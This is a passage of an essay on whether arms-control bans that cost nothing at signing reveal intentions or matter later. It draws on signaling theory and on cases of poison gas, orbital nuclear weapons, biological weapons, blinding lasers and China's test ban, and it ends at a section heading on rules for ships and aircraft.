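The end of New START is a test of this kind. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, President Trump declined President Putin's proposal to keep the treaty's central limits for another year. If either country soon deploys many more warheads than the treaty allowed, using plans it made while the treaty was in force, the limits were probably restraining it. But the United States might also add warheads because of China's nuclear build-up.

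## Can an agreement that costs nothing reveal a rival's intentions?

Even a treaty that changes nobody's behaviour directly could be useful if the signatories learn something about each other from it. Suppose Moscow's signature on the Seabed Treaty in 1971 had shown Washington that the Soviet leaders were less hostile than it had thought. Both sides might then have built fewer missiles on land, although neither had planned to put any on the ocean floor.

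A hostile government also wants to look peaceful, since a rival that feels safe is easier to surprise. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence of a state's intentions. A *signal*, such as a diplomatic note, has a meaning that sender and receiver both understand, but a liar can send it as easily as an honest government. An *index* is evidence that the receiver thinks the sender couldn't easily fake, because it is tied to the sender's actual capabilities or intentions. An intercepted order to an army is an index, as long as the sender doesn't know that anyone is listening. By these definitions, signing a ban that requires no military sacrifice is only a signal.

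### Signals that a liar would not send

Later scholars use the word "signal" more loosely and ask what makes one believable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways a government can make its word credible by accepting a cost. It can *sink costs*, which means spending money or effort up front that it can't recover. Mobilising troops is the standard example, though not a pure one, because it also improves the chance of winning. Or it can *tie its hands*, which means arranging to bear a cost only if it later breaks its word. A president who makes a promise on television loses nothing while he keeps it, but if he breaks it, voters may punish him, which political scientists call an *audience cost*.

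Reassuring a rival often requires a greater sacrifice than threatening one, because a state that scraps missiles to show its good intentions is weaker afterwards even if it was honest. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in 2000 that such a gesture can succeed only if a peaceful state is willing to run greater risks for cooperation than a hostile state would be.

Suppose a peaceful government values the cooperation that would follow a concession at 10 units, while a hostile one, which only wants its rival to relax, values the result at 4. If making the concession means a loss of 6 units, only the peaceful government would make it, so it is good evidence of peaceful intentions. If the loss were 2, both would make the concession, and if it were 12, neither would. Both would also agree to a ban that required no military sacrifice, so their agreement wouldn't show which one was peaceful.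 Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War, of which the INF Treaty is a well-known example.

Scholars disagree about how often states can find a concession that is large enough to be credible but not too risky to make. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the dispute, "offensive realists" believe states must assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Others think peaceful states should always be able to find such a concession.

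Governments reasoned in a similar way long before anyone modeled it. In the 1830s the great powers agreed in London to make Belgium neutral, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, argued that this should reassure France. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) quotes his claim that the Belgian fortresses had disappeared as points of attack on French territory, and that the other powers had closed their own natural route to the French frontier. Palmerston called these "unequivocal proofs of the pacific spirit" of those powers. But the agreement closed the route only on paper, and in 1914 Germany attacked France through Belgium, even though Prussia, which later unified Germany, had been one of the guarantors.

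### How much to infer from a signature

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a rival's signature should change a government's view of its intentions. In a hypothetical example, a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and proposes either a ban that would not weaken the rival militarily or one that would.

| Proposed ban | Peaceful states that sign | Hostile states that sign | Chance that a signatory is peaceful | Chance that a refuser is peaceful |
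|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costless | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Costly | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

Among 200 such rivals, 100 of each type, the costless ban would attract 95 peaceful signatories and 90 hostile ones, so 51 percent of the signatories would be peaceful. Five peaceful states and ten hostile ones would refuse, so a third of the refusers would be peaceful. The costly ban would attract only 70 signatories, but 60 of them would be peaceful.

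Signing a ban that requires no military sacrifice therefore raises the estimate by about one percentage point, while refusing lowers it by 17. A government that proposes such a ban will usually learn almost nothing, because 185 of the 200 rivals sign. It learns more in the rare case where the rival refuses to renounce something it was thought not to want.

This result assumes that peaceful states have few other reasons to refuse. A parliament may dislike treaties in general, or a government may see the proposal as propaganda. If peaceful states refused the costless ban 10 percent of the time, as hostile ones do, a refusal would be no evidence of hostility. Hostile governments can also realize that a refusal looks bad and sign more often as a result.

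The effect of a signature also depends on how suspicious the government was beforehand. If it initially saw only a 10 percent chance that its rival was peaceful, a signature on the costless ban would raise that estimate to 10.5 percent. A signature on the costly ban would raise it only to 40 percent, so the government would still think its rival was probably hostile.

Even many agreements that require no military sacrifice would be weak evidence of a rival's intentions. In this example, it would take about 33 signatures on such bans to change the estimate as much as one signature on the ban that does require a sacrifice, and that assumes each signature is independent evidence. They wouldn't be independent, since a hostile state that signs one harmless text to look peaceful will probably sign the next for the same reason.

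### When cheap talk can inform

A statement is *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such a statement can still be informative if the speaker and listener partly want the same thing.

Suppose a navy asks a rival to stop exercising nearby while it recovers a sunken submarine. The work may take anything from 0 to 100 days, with every length equally likely. The rival is willing to stay away for exactly as long as the work takes, but the navy would like 10 days more. The rival can't trust an exact figure, because the navy would exaggerate. But it can trust a report that the work will be either "short", meaning under 30 days, or "long". It waits for the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 days for "short" and 65 for "long". If the work needs 20 days, the navy wants a wait of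 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the navy has no reason to lie. If the navy wanted 25 or more extra days, the rival could not believe any report.

Military rivals usually both want to avoid an accidental war, so they have reason to believe much of what they tell each other over a hotline. But peaceful and hostile governments alike want their rivals to relax, so both will say they are peaceful, and a rival can infer nothing from the claim. A ban that takes away no military advantage might therefore help two states agree on what counts as a provocation, much as Morrow argues that treaties help armies agree on what counts as a war crime. It would not show whether either state is planning a provocation.

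The political scientist Anne Sartori argued in 2002 that governments often tell the truth because a reputation for honesty is useful. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to persuade others in the next dispute. Rivals that negotiate for decades have some reason to protect this reputation, but only if the other side could discover a lie. A ban that requires no military sacrifice gives them little chance to improve it, because keeping an easy promise is poor evidence that a government will keep a difficult one.

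Robert Trager, another political scientist, has argued that even private threats can be informative because they are dangerous to make. A country that receives one may arm itself or look for allies, so a sensible government won't threaten it over something trivial. A promise of restraint gives a rival no reason to prepare for war, so Trager's argument mostly does not apply to it. But a promise can also be risky if it alarms the speaker's allies. If an American assurance to Beijing worried Tokyo, it could strain the alliance with Japan, and Beijing could learn something from Washington's willingness to take that risk.

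### How people read signals

These theories assume that people interpret signals sensibly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) tested this on 1,707 American adults recruited online and added two mechanisms to Fearon's. A state pays *installment costs* in the future whatever happens, as with the upkeep of a foreign military base. It pays *reducible costs* at once but can recover them by keeping its word. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight will lose fewer civilians if it does fight.

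Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The threat's cost to Country X was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Type of cost | Average rating, no cost | Average rating, low cost | Average rating, high cost |
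|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only when X could recover it. With the other three types of cost, people rated the low-cost threat as slightly less credible than the costless one, though these differences could be due to chance. Perhaps they thought a government willing to accept only a small cost wasn't serious. A high installment cost didn't make a statistically significant difference compared with no cost either.

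In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of participants found even the costless threat credible. Ratings for costless threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, although only the descriptions differed. That gap is wider than the one between no sunk cost and the highest sunk cost, which suggests that wording influenced participants at least as much as some of the costs did.

These were threats between invented countries, and people may find reassurance harder to believe than a threat. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents saw mobilising even a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but didn't see removing a large part as conciliatory. If officials react the same way, a government that makes a real concession will gain less trust than it would if they followed Bayes' rule.

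*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2019) reports two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Americans most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart. In the Bayesian example, by contrast, a costly signature reassures both trusting and suspicious governments.

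It isn't clear how far this applies to the people who make foreign policy. Quek cites a study in which a very senior group responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. But Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) suggests that leaders often attend to other evidence. It examines how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, such as those from meetings with their counterparts, while intelligence agencies concentrated on the rival's military forces. A president who liked his counterpart at the signing ceremony might therefore infer too much from a treaty that cost nothing.

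### Adding a cost to a costless text

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI. It suggested public commitments to test AI models as an example of tying hands. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs could come from long-term verification and from tools that account for how data centres use AI chips. Governments or companies could take on reducible costs by investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can better understand.

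All these measures impose some burden, but accepting a burden is evidence of good intentions only if a hostile government would be less willing to accept it. A hostile government would probably want testing facilities and interpretable models too, because its own armed forces need AI they can rely on. The chip-accounting tools seem more promising, at least if foreigners can see the results, since a government with a secret programme would have more to hide.

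The most detailed later treatment is *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. It treats private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, which is weak evidence but not worthless, especially when officials repeat the same message over years.

Patell and Guest are pessimistic about sunk and installment costs. In the earlier example of a concession, the hostile government valued its rival's trust at only 4. But if that trust gave it time to gain overwhelming power, it might value the trust at 100, and would then give up more for it than a peaceful government would. They also point out that intentions can change, because new leaders take office or because power tempts the existing ones. A government could sincerely promise restraint and still break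 the promise once it had that power.

They see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets held in escrow that a government forfeits if it breaks its promise. Even a large deposit might be small compared with the gains from domination, and governments have little experience with such arrangements. But an adversary that doubts whether anyone can gain such a lead needs less reassurance, so modest signals might be enough to prevent a war.

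Inspection is perhaps the most direct way to add a cost to an ordinary costless ban. A government that plans to cheat has more to fear from inspectors than one that doesn't, so accepting them is better evidence of its intentions than signing the ban. Refusing them is weaker evidence, because even a state that complies may have other secrets to protect, as Coe and Vaynman argue about Iraq. In Quek's experiment, costs that a state would incur only later did little to convince people, so a promise of inspections might also be less convincing than the actual arrival of inspectors.

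Publicity at home could also expose leaders to audience costs, the political punishment for breaking a public promise, but the evidence is mixed. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek cites, studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But voters can punish only the violations they hear about, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

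A government can also write its promise into domestic law. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls "low-hanging fruit". In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2025) argues that the United States should put human oversight of nuclear decisions into law, though she doesn't think this is enough by itself. A president who wanted to abandon the rule would then have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it.

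Presidents can change their own orders much more easily. In CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), Owen Daniels discussed President Biden's executive order on AI and stressed the importance of clear signals. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Foreign governments may also misunderstand what a domestic rule requires. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that even Pentagon officials often say the United States requires a human "in the loop" of autonomous weapons, although the directive that governs these weapons contains no such requirement. In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that directive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). A rival that had treated the directive as a promise of human control would have misunderstood it,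 and the Pentagon could rewrite it in three months without asking Congress.

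## What became of bans that were cheap when signed?

A ban on a weapon nobody wants reveals little about a rival's intentions, but it may still matter if the weapon later becomes useful. A government that then wants the weapon has to break the ban, find a way around it or leave the treaty. Governments have faced this choice over poison gas and biological weapons, and Russia may now face it over nuclear weapons in orbit. Governments banned blinding lasers just as the first ones came on the market. China's case is different because it signed several easy agreements before a hard one, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

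### Gas shells

In 1899 delegates at the Hague Peace Conference banned shells that spread poison gas. The political scientist Richard Price, interviewed in BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, calls the ban "almost a throwaway", because nobody had the weapon and the delegates thought the ban would harm none of them. In ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gas. The promise applied only to wars between the parties and lapsed if a country outside the agreement joined the war. The ban covered only use, as EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* points out, so states could still develop and store gas shells.

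Two naval powers, the United States and Britain, refused even this. Alfred Mahan, the American delegate, argued that the shells didn't exist yet, so nobody could prove they were inhumane. Britain joined only in August 1907, according to a diplomatic note in its foreign ministry's treaty records, FCDO (1907). A government may want to keep an option open even when its armed forces have no plan to use it.

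The First World War made gas look valuable, though only after several early failures that Scharre and Lamberth describe. French tear gas grenades achieved nothing in August 1914, and neither did 3,000 German irritant shells in October. In January 1915 Germany fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops, but the gas liquefied in the cold. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops.

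By then the armies were stuck in trenches. According to the reconstruction in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, the German commander Erich von Falkenhayn reasoned that whoever broke the stalemate would win, and that gas would help by killing more of the enemy. He also wanted a weapon that German industry could produce without too much strain. The developer of a British gas weapon calculated that mass production would cut the cost of killing a German to sixteen shillings. The generals overestimated gas, which killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

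When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration banned only projectiles and that its soldiers had used canisters. Scharre and Lamberth call this technically correct but clearly against the spirit of the ban, and they note that Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Britain released chlorine from canisters a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. At most, the ban affected how armies delivered gas for part of one year.

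Price (2013) thinks the 1899 declaration against gas mattered more after it had failed. In *The World's Red Line*, he argues that people objected to gas even when armies used it only against soldiers, whereas other new weapons caused special outrage only when they killed civilians or the wounded. He attributes much of this difference to the declaration. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of poison gas however an army delivered it, which removed Germany's excuse that the declaration didn't cover its method of delivery.

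The existing rule against gas may partly explain why governments singled it out, if horror alone does not. According to Price, soldiers disagreed about whether gas was more horrible than other weapons. Some wrote of it as one misery among many, and in 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it one of the most humane weapons of warfare.

The major powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas and hardly used them on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth think the 1925 treaty helped but was not decisive, because both sides knew that gas would bring retaliation in kind without much military advantage. Price objects that fear of retaliation can't explain why, in many wars, countries with gas didn't use it on enemies that had none. He also quotes Alden Waitt, an American general who considered gas the most promising weapon against Japanese troops in caves, though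 Waitt had reason to recommend it because he served in the army's Chemical Warfare Service.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither superpower had much reason to put them there. A missile in a silo is always ready and can be guarded by a crew, while a bomb in a low orbit passes over its target only at certain times, is hard to repair, and might come down in the wrong country if it develops a fault.

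The Soviet Union accepted the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit while it was developing something close to an orbital bomb. Its fractional orbital bombardment system would send a warhead into low orbit and brake it before it had gone all the way round the Earth. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, away from the radars that watched the northern routes. In November 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviets appeared to be testing such a system, but said it didn't violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The Soviet Union deployed 18 of these missiles from 1969 and retired them in the early 1980s, after SALT II had banned them by name.

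Satellites have since become much more important in war. Ukraine's army depends heavily on the commercial Starlink network, and a nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites at once. In early 2024 the Biden administration alleged that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Kommersant's *На орбиту запущена утка* recounts that Washington suspected a satellite called Cosmos-2553 but published no evidence that it carried anything nuclear. After talks between the two governments failed, the dispute moved to the UN Security Council. Russia vetoed an American and Japanese resolution there that reaffirmed the 1967 ban and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Russia's own draft, which called for keeping all weapons out of space, also failed.

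The allegation became more specific in November 2026. David (2026), in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, describes a US Defense Intelligence Agency report warning that such a weapon could disable thousands of satellites. On 23 November several German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. Russia had supposedly built it several years earlier and stored it near Moscow, and could launch it within 60 days. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, can't tell how confident the analysts were because the wording varied across the German stories: Russia "could" launch it, Western services "assume" it intends to, and it "apparently plans" to.

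The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda, and German officials would not confirm them (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Cole that he saw no evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit (*What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). The analyst Maksim Starchak told elDiarioAR that he thinks Russia could do it but would damage its own satellites and China's (*¿Guerra nuclear en el espacio?*). He believes that President Putin mainly wants something to trade away in future arms talks.

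As of 24 November 2026, nobody had publicly shown that Russia had put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Even if the reports are accurate, a finished satellite on the ground does not violate the treaty, which forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not building them for that purpose. The treaty might have helped keep it there for several years, but Russia might also have had no use for it yet.

### Biological weapons

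In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The country had to close working laboratories and a production plant and destroy its stocks. But American officials considered germs of little use on the battlefield because they act slowly and depend on the weather. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and germ weapons might help countries too poor to build nuclear ones.

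The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, turned Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons into a treaty. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling them but provides for no inspections. By Washington's own judgement the ban required no military sacrifice, since Nixon had given up the weapons without waiting for the Soviets.

Moscow signed the convention but then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, which turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Scientists had recently learned how to transfer genes between organisms, and some Soviet biologists persuaded the leadership that this would make much better weapons possible. Soviet officials also suspected that the Americans were still running a secret programme.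 So Soviet leaders were coming to see germ weapons as more valuable at about the time the two governments banned them.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused it of violating the Biological Weapons Convention but didn't learn the full scale of the Soviet weapons programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

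Even some sceptics of arms control see a possible use for the convention. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, think Gray's paradox may well explain the violations they studied. But they still list the convention among agreements that might be valuable for setting international norms, even though states can't verify them and will inevitably violate them. The convention didn't make the Soviet Union give up its weapons, but it did make the Soviets hide their programme behind a civilian front, which they would have had less reason to do if the weapons had been legal.

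### Blinding lasers

The campaign against blinding lasers began while they were still experimental. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a conference of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes the laws of war. Many governments considered the subject science fiction. The ICRC later published a pamphlet that compared lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

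By 1995 the US Army was developing the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device for attacking enemy optical equipment that could also damage the eyes of anyone looking through that equipment. China was marketing a portable laser, the ZM-87, with sales literature that mentioned injuring an enemy's eyes. During 1995 the Pentagon reversed its position and renounced lasers meant to blind people, and it cancelled its programme shortly before the next round of talks. That October, governments adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It had 110 parties by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

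An army that could already shoot enemy soldiers gained little by blinding them. The protocol on blinding laser weapons also let armed forces keep the lasers they used most, because it does not cover blindness that results incidentally from other military uses of lasers, such as measuring distances or guiding bombs. The Pentagon had wanted this exception.

Scharre and Lamberth write that the ban on blinding lasers has worked remarkably well so far, but it is hard to tell how much the ban achieved. The Pentagon cancelled its programme before the protocol existed, though the timing suggests that the campaign and the approaching talks influenced the decision. The Pentagon might well have kept a weapon of greater military value despite that pressure. No army is known to have badly needed blinding lasers since then, so governments have had no strong reason to break the protocol.

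### China's path to the test ban

China mostly stayed outside arms control until it joined the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980. It then accepted several agreements that required little of its armed forces, including the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties in 1983. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which was much more demanding. China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and its weapons scientists were still developing smaller warheads.

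The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tried to explain this change in *Social States* (2008). In Geneva, Chinese diplomats at first largely copied what other delegations did. But they had to write working papers, answer technical questions and report home, and the government needed specialists for this work. A small community of arms control experts grew up in the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the nuclear weapons laboratories. They met foreign experts regularly and learned what other governments expected of a responsible major power.

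For some time during the test ban talks, China insisted on an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for large construction projects, and objected to letting countries use their own intelligence as grounds for an inspection. It gave way on both points, carried out its last announced test in July 1996 and signed in September. Johnston finds that neither threats nor rewards explain this well. He puts more weight on China's concern for its image, especially among developing countries, most of which wanted the treaty. Blocking it would have left China isolated in a forum where it had spent 16 years building a reputation.

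China may have had other reasons to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It finished a series of tests just before it stopped testing, so the ban was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been a few years earlier. The ban also held back the United States and Russia, and it put pressure on India, which had not openly tested a weapon since 1974. But those first two countries had far more data from past explosions, so the ban probably hurt China more. The treaty has not entered into force, and China has signed but not ratified it.

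Johnston's account doesn't show that the earlier, easy treaties changed China's policy by themselves. Taking part in the Geneva conference for years may have changed it more than signing any treaty did. China's leaders were also opening the economy and seeking better relations with other countries, which could explain both the easy agreements and the hard one.

### How an easy ban can matter later

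An early ban can fix a rule before the weapon has defenders, as the 1899 conference did for gas. The conference also banned expanding bullets, which Britain already made and defended vigorously at The Hague. But no army was yet attached to gas shells, and opposition to that ban came from governments that wanted to keep their options open. After the First World War, gas had defenders too. Scharre and Lamberth quote General Amos Fries, head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, who thought it as "sportsman-like" to fight with chemicals as with machine guns. The United States joined the Geneva Protocol only in 1975.

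Adopting the ban on gas early did little to protect it. Once commanders thought gas might win the war, they needed only months to build up the support the weapon had lacked.

A ban can also give officials who dislike a weapon a legal argument against it. In the dispute over lasers, American critics could cite the older principle that weapons should not cause unnecessary suffering. This works only if the critics know about the weapon. Foreign ministries may often be likely to support a treaty, but they are also easy to keep uninformed. The Soviet biological programme was so secret that few of the diplomats who defended Moscow's record could have objected to it.

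The offices and experts that grow up around agreements seem to have mattered most in China. Neither the 1899 declaration nor the Biological Weapons Convention created an organisation, so nobody was responsible for maintaining those rules between conferences. A new office can just as easily work against a ban, as the Chemical Warfare Service did. A treaty is more likely to gain lasting supporters if it requires regular meetings or reports that somebody has to prepare.

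Finally, a rule lets other countries accuse a violator of something definite. *Asphyxiating Gases*, a newspaper report of the time, records that Lord Kitchener reminded the House of Lords six days after the attack at Ypres that Germany had signed the declaration. The accusation did not stop Germany, and Britain soon used gas too. More than a century later, Russia had the 1967 treaty to answer to when the reports about Sputnik-S appeared, and its embassy insisted that Russia's activities in space complied with its international obligations, according to Enikos' *ΝΑΤΟ*.

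Governments vary in their willingness to condemn violations of a ban. Price points out that the Reagan administration played down Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s, whereas President Obama treated a chemical attack in Syria in 2013 as crossing a "red line". The rule against using gas was essentially the same in both cases.

### How an easy ban can do harm

A ban might make a government feel safer than it is. The usual example is the Biological Weapons Convention, since the Soviet programme grew while the United States had none. Nixon had already closed the American programme more than two years before the convention opened for signature, without requiring the Soviets to disarm. If the treaty did harm, it probably did so by making Western governments less suspicious, so that they looked less hard for Soviet weapons and spent less on defences against them.

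A treaty can also provide cover for cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention allows germs and toxins for protective and peaceful purposes, because vaccine makers need them. The Soviet agency Biopreparat exploited the resemblance between vaccine plants and weapons plants. That resemblance was a bigger problem than the treaty's wording, since Biopreparat could have claimed to make medicines without any treaty. But the signature also helped, because Soviet diplomats could point to it whenever anyone became suspicious.

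The third danger is that an easy agreement reduces the pressure on governments to reach a harder one. In the late 1960s, Britain proposed to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the Soviet Union and several other countries objected that governments would then lose interest in a chemical ban. The Soviets gave way in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention included a promise to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993.

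Critics had feared that a separate treaty on biological weapons would delay a ban on chemical weapons, and the delay lasted more than 20 years. But armies valued chemical weapons more, and a ban on them required inspections of the chemical industry, which the Soviet Union refused for most of that time. If governments had insisted on a joint treaty, they might have had no treaty on either kind of weapon until the end of the Cold War.

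### Value and visibility

Two differences between the cases seem especially important: whether the banned capability became valuable, and whether other countries could see cheating.

| Ban | Did the capability become valuable? | Could others see cheating? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Yes, in the eyes of generals by 1915 | Use, yes; preparation, hardly | Both sides soon broke it |
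| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Not for decades, perhaps now | A launch, yes; the cargo, much less | No confirmed violation |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes, in Moscow | Very little | The Soviet Union cheated for about two decades |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Apparently not | Injuries, yes; development, less | States have mostly complied |
| Nuclear tests, signed by China in 1996 | It already was | Large explosions, yes; very small ones, less | China announced no further tests |

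Like the Seabed Treaty, the bans on orbital weapons and blinding lasers have good records that prove little, because for decades states had little use for what they forbade. When gas and germ weapons became attractive, at least one party broke the ban. The response seems to have depended partly on whether other states could see the violation. Everyone at Ypres could see the gas, so the Allies retaliated within months, and by the next world war each side expected the other to retaliate against a gas attack. The Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden, so other governments had much less reason to respond.

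The 1899 ban failed, however, even though violations were visible. Germany knew that its enemies would notice the chlorine and attacked anyway, perhaps because its commanders hoped to win before retaliation mattered. Both conditions favoured arms control more in the test ban than in the biological case, since instruments can detect all but very small explosions. But the test ban required a significant sacrifice from the start, so it isn't evidence that a ban requiring little sacrifice at first will hold when it requires more.

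None of the five cases clearly shows that a ban requiring no military sacrifice stopped a state that later came to want the weapon badly. The best evidence that such bans had later influence is indirect. Price argues that the gas ban shaped the stronger treaty of 1925, and Johnston describes how China changed after it joined the Geneva conference. In both cases, a later and more demanding agreement eventually restrained states.

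Five cases can disprove a sweeping claim. If Price is right about gas, for example, a ban that fails in its first war can still have an effect later. But five cases can't show how often bans that require little military sacrifice end up mattering. These are famous cases, and historians are less likely to study bans that states quietly kept or forgot. The table also simplifies, because the weapons differed in many other ways and the value of each depended on who was judging. Anyone who knows that the Soviet Union cheated will naturally conclude that it valued biological weapons, whereas nobody can be sure how much any army wanted blinding lasers.

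The satellite Sputnik-S could provide a sixth observation, or at least complete one of the five. If Russia launches it, other countries will be able to track it within hours but may still disagree about whether it carries a nuclear weapon.

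## Can states prohibit an accident that nobody intends?

Some government might one day want gas shells or orbital bombs, but no government wants a missile to launch by mistake, or two warships to collide and start a war. Rival states have nevertheless made agreements about such accidents, and these differ greatly in what they required of armed forces. An *outcome ban* forbids a result, whatever conduct led to it. A *conduct ban* forbids specified acts, whether or not harm follows. For example, a traffic law against causing crashes would be an outcome ban, while a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a conduct ban.

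Lawyers make a related distinction between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. A carrier who agrees to deliver a parcel breaks the contract if it never arrives, but a doctor owes only competent treatment, even if the patient dies. International courts tend to treat duties to prevent harm as obligations of conduct. In 2007, for example, the International Court of Justice held that states must use all the means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, but don't breach that duty merely because a genocide happens.

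The legal categories don't quite match the two kinds of ban. A duty to do one's best to prevent an accident specifies a result to avoid but requires only effort, and the state can choose its own precautions. A conduct ban removes some of that choice. A rule against accidents can therefore be very strict, if any accident breaks it even when the state took every precaution, or very loose, if everyone reads it as a promise to try.

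### Why everyone can sign

Suppose a navy gains 4 units a year by sailing very close to its rival's aircraft carriers, where it can watch them and disturb their flights. This creates a 1 percent chance each year of a clash in which each country would lose 300 units, or an average of 3 a year. The navy still has a net gain of 1 unit a year, so it carries on. If both navies do this, each country gains 4 units a year and loses an average of 6, 3 of those because of the other side's ships, so both would be better off if both kept away.

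Each government could sincerely promise to avoid clashes, and nothing would change, because both already count a clash as a loss of 300. They would have to give up the 4 units only if the agreement banned close sailing. A ban on clashes would therefore require no military sacrifice, unlike a ban on close sailing, which would still leave each country 2 units better off overall.

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973, is close to a pure outcome rule. The two governments agree to act to prevent dangerous crises between them, avoid military confrontations and "exclude the outbreak of nuclear war" (FAS, 1973). They also promise not to threaten or use force, a duty they already had under the United Nations Charter. The agreement's one procedural duty, according to FAS's *Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement*, is to consult each other when a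 nuclear confrontation threatens. The agreement did not require either side to give up any weapon, deployment or manoeuvre.

The Soviets had asked for much more, first proposing that the two countries unconditionally renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger found this unacceptable because it would have undermined NATO's plan to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons if necessary. He later described the final text as a rather banal statement that both sides wanted peace, though he thought it marginally useful because the Soviets could not attack NATO or move against the Middle East without violating it. Less than four months after the signing, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the superpowers came close to a clash over it. They avoided one, but they had the same reasons to do so before they signed the agreement.

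### Rules for ships and aircraft

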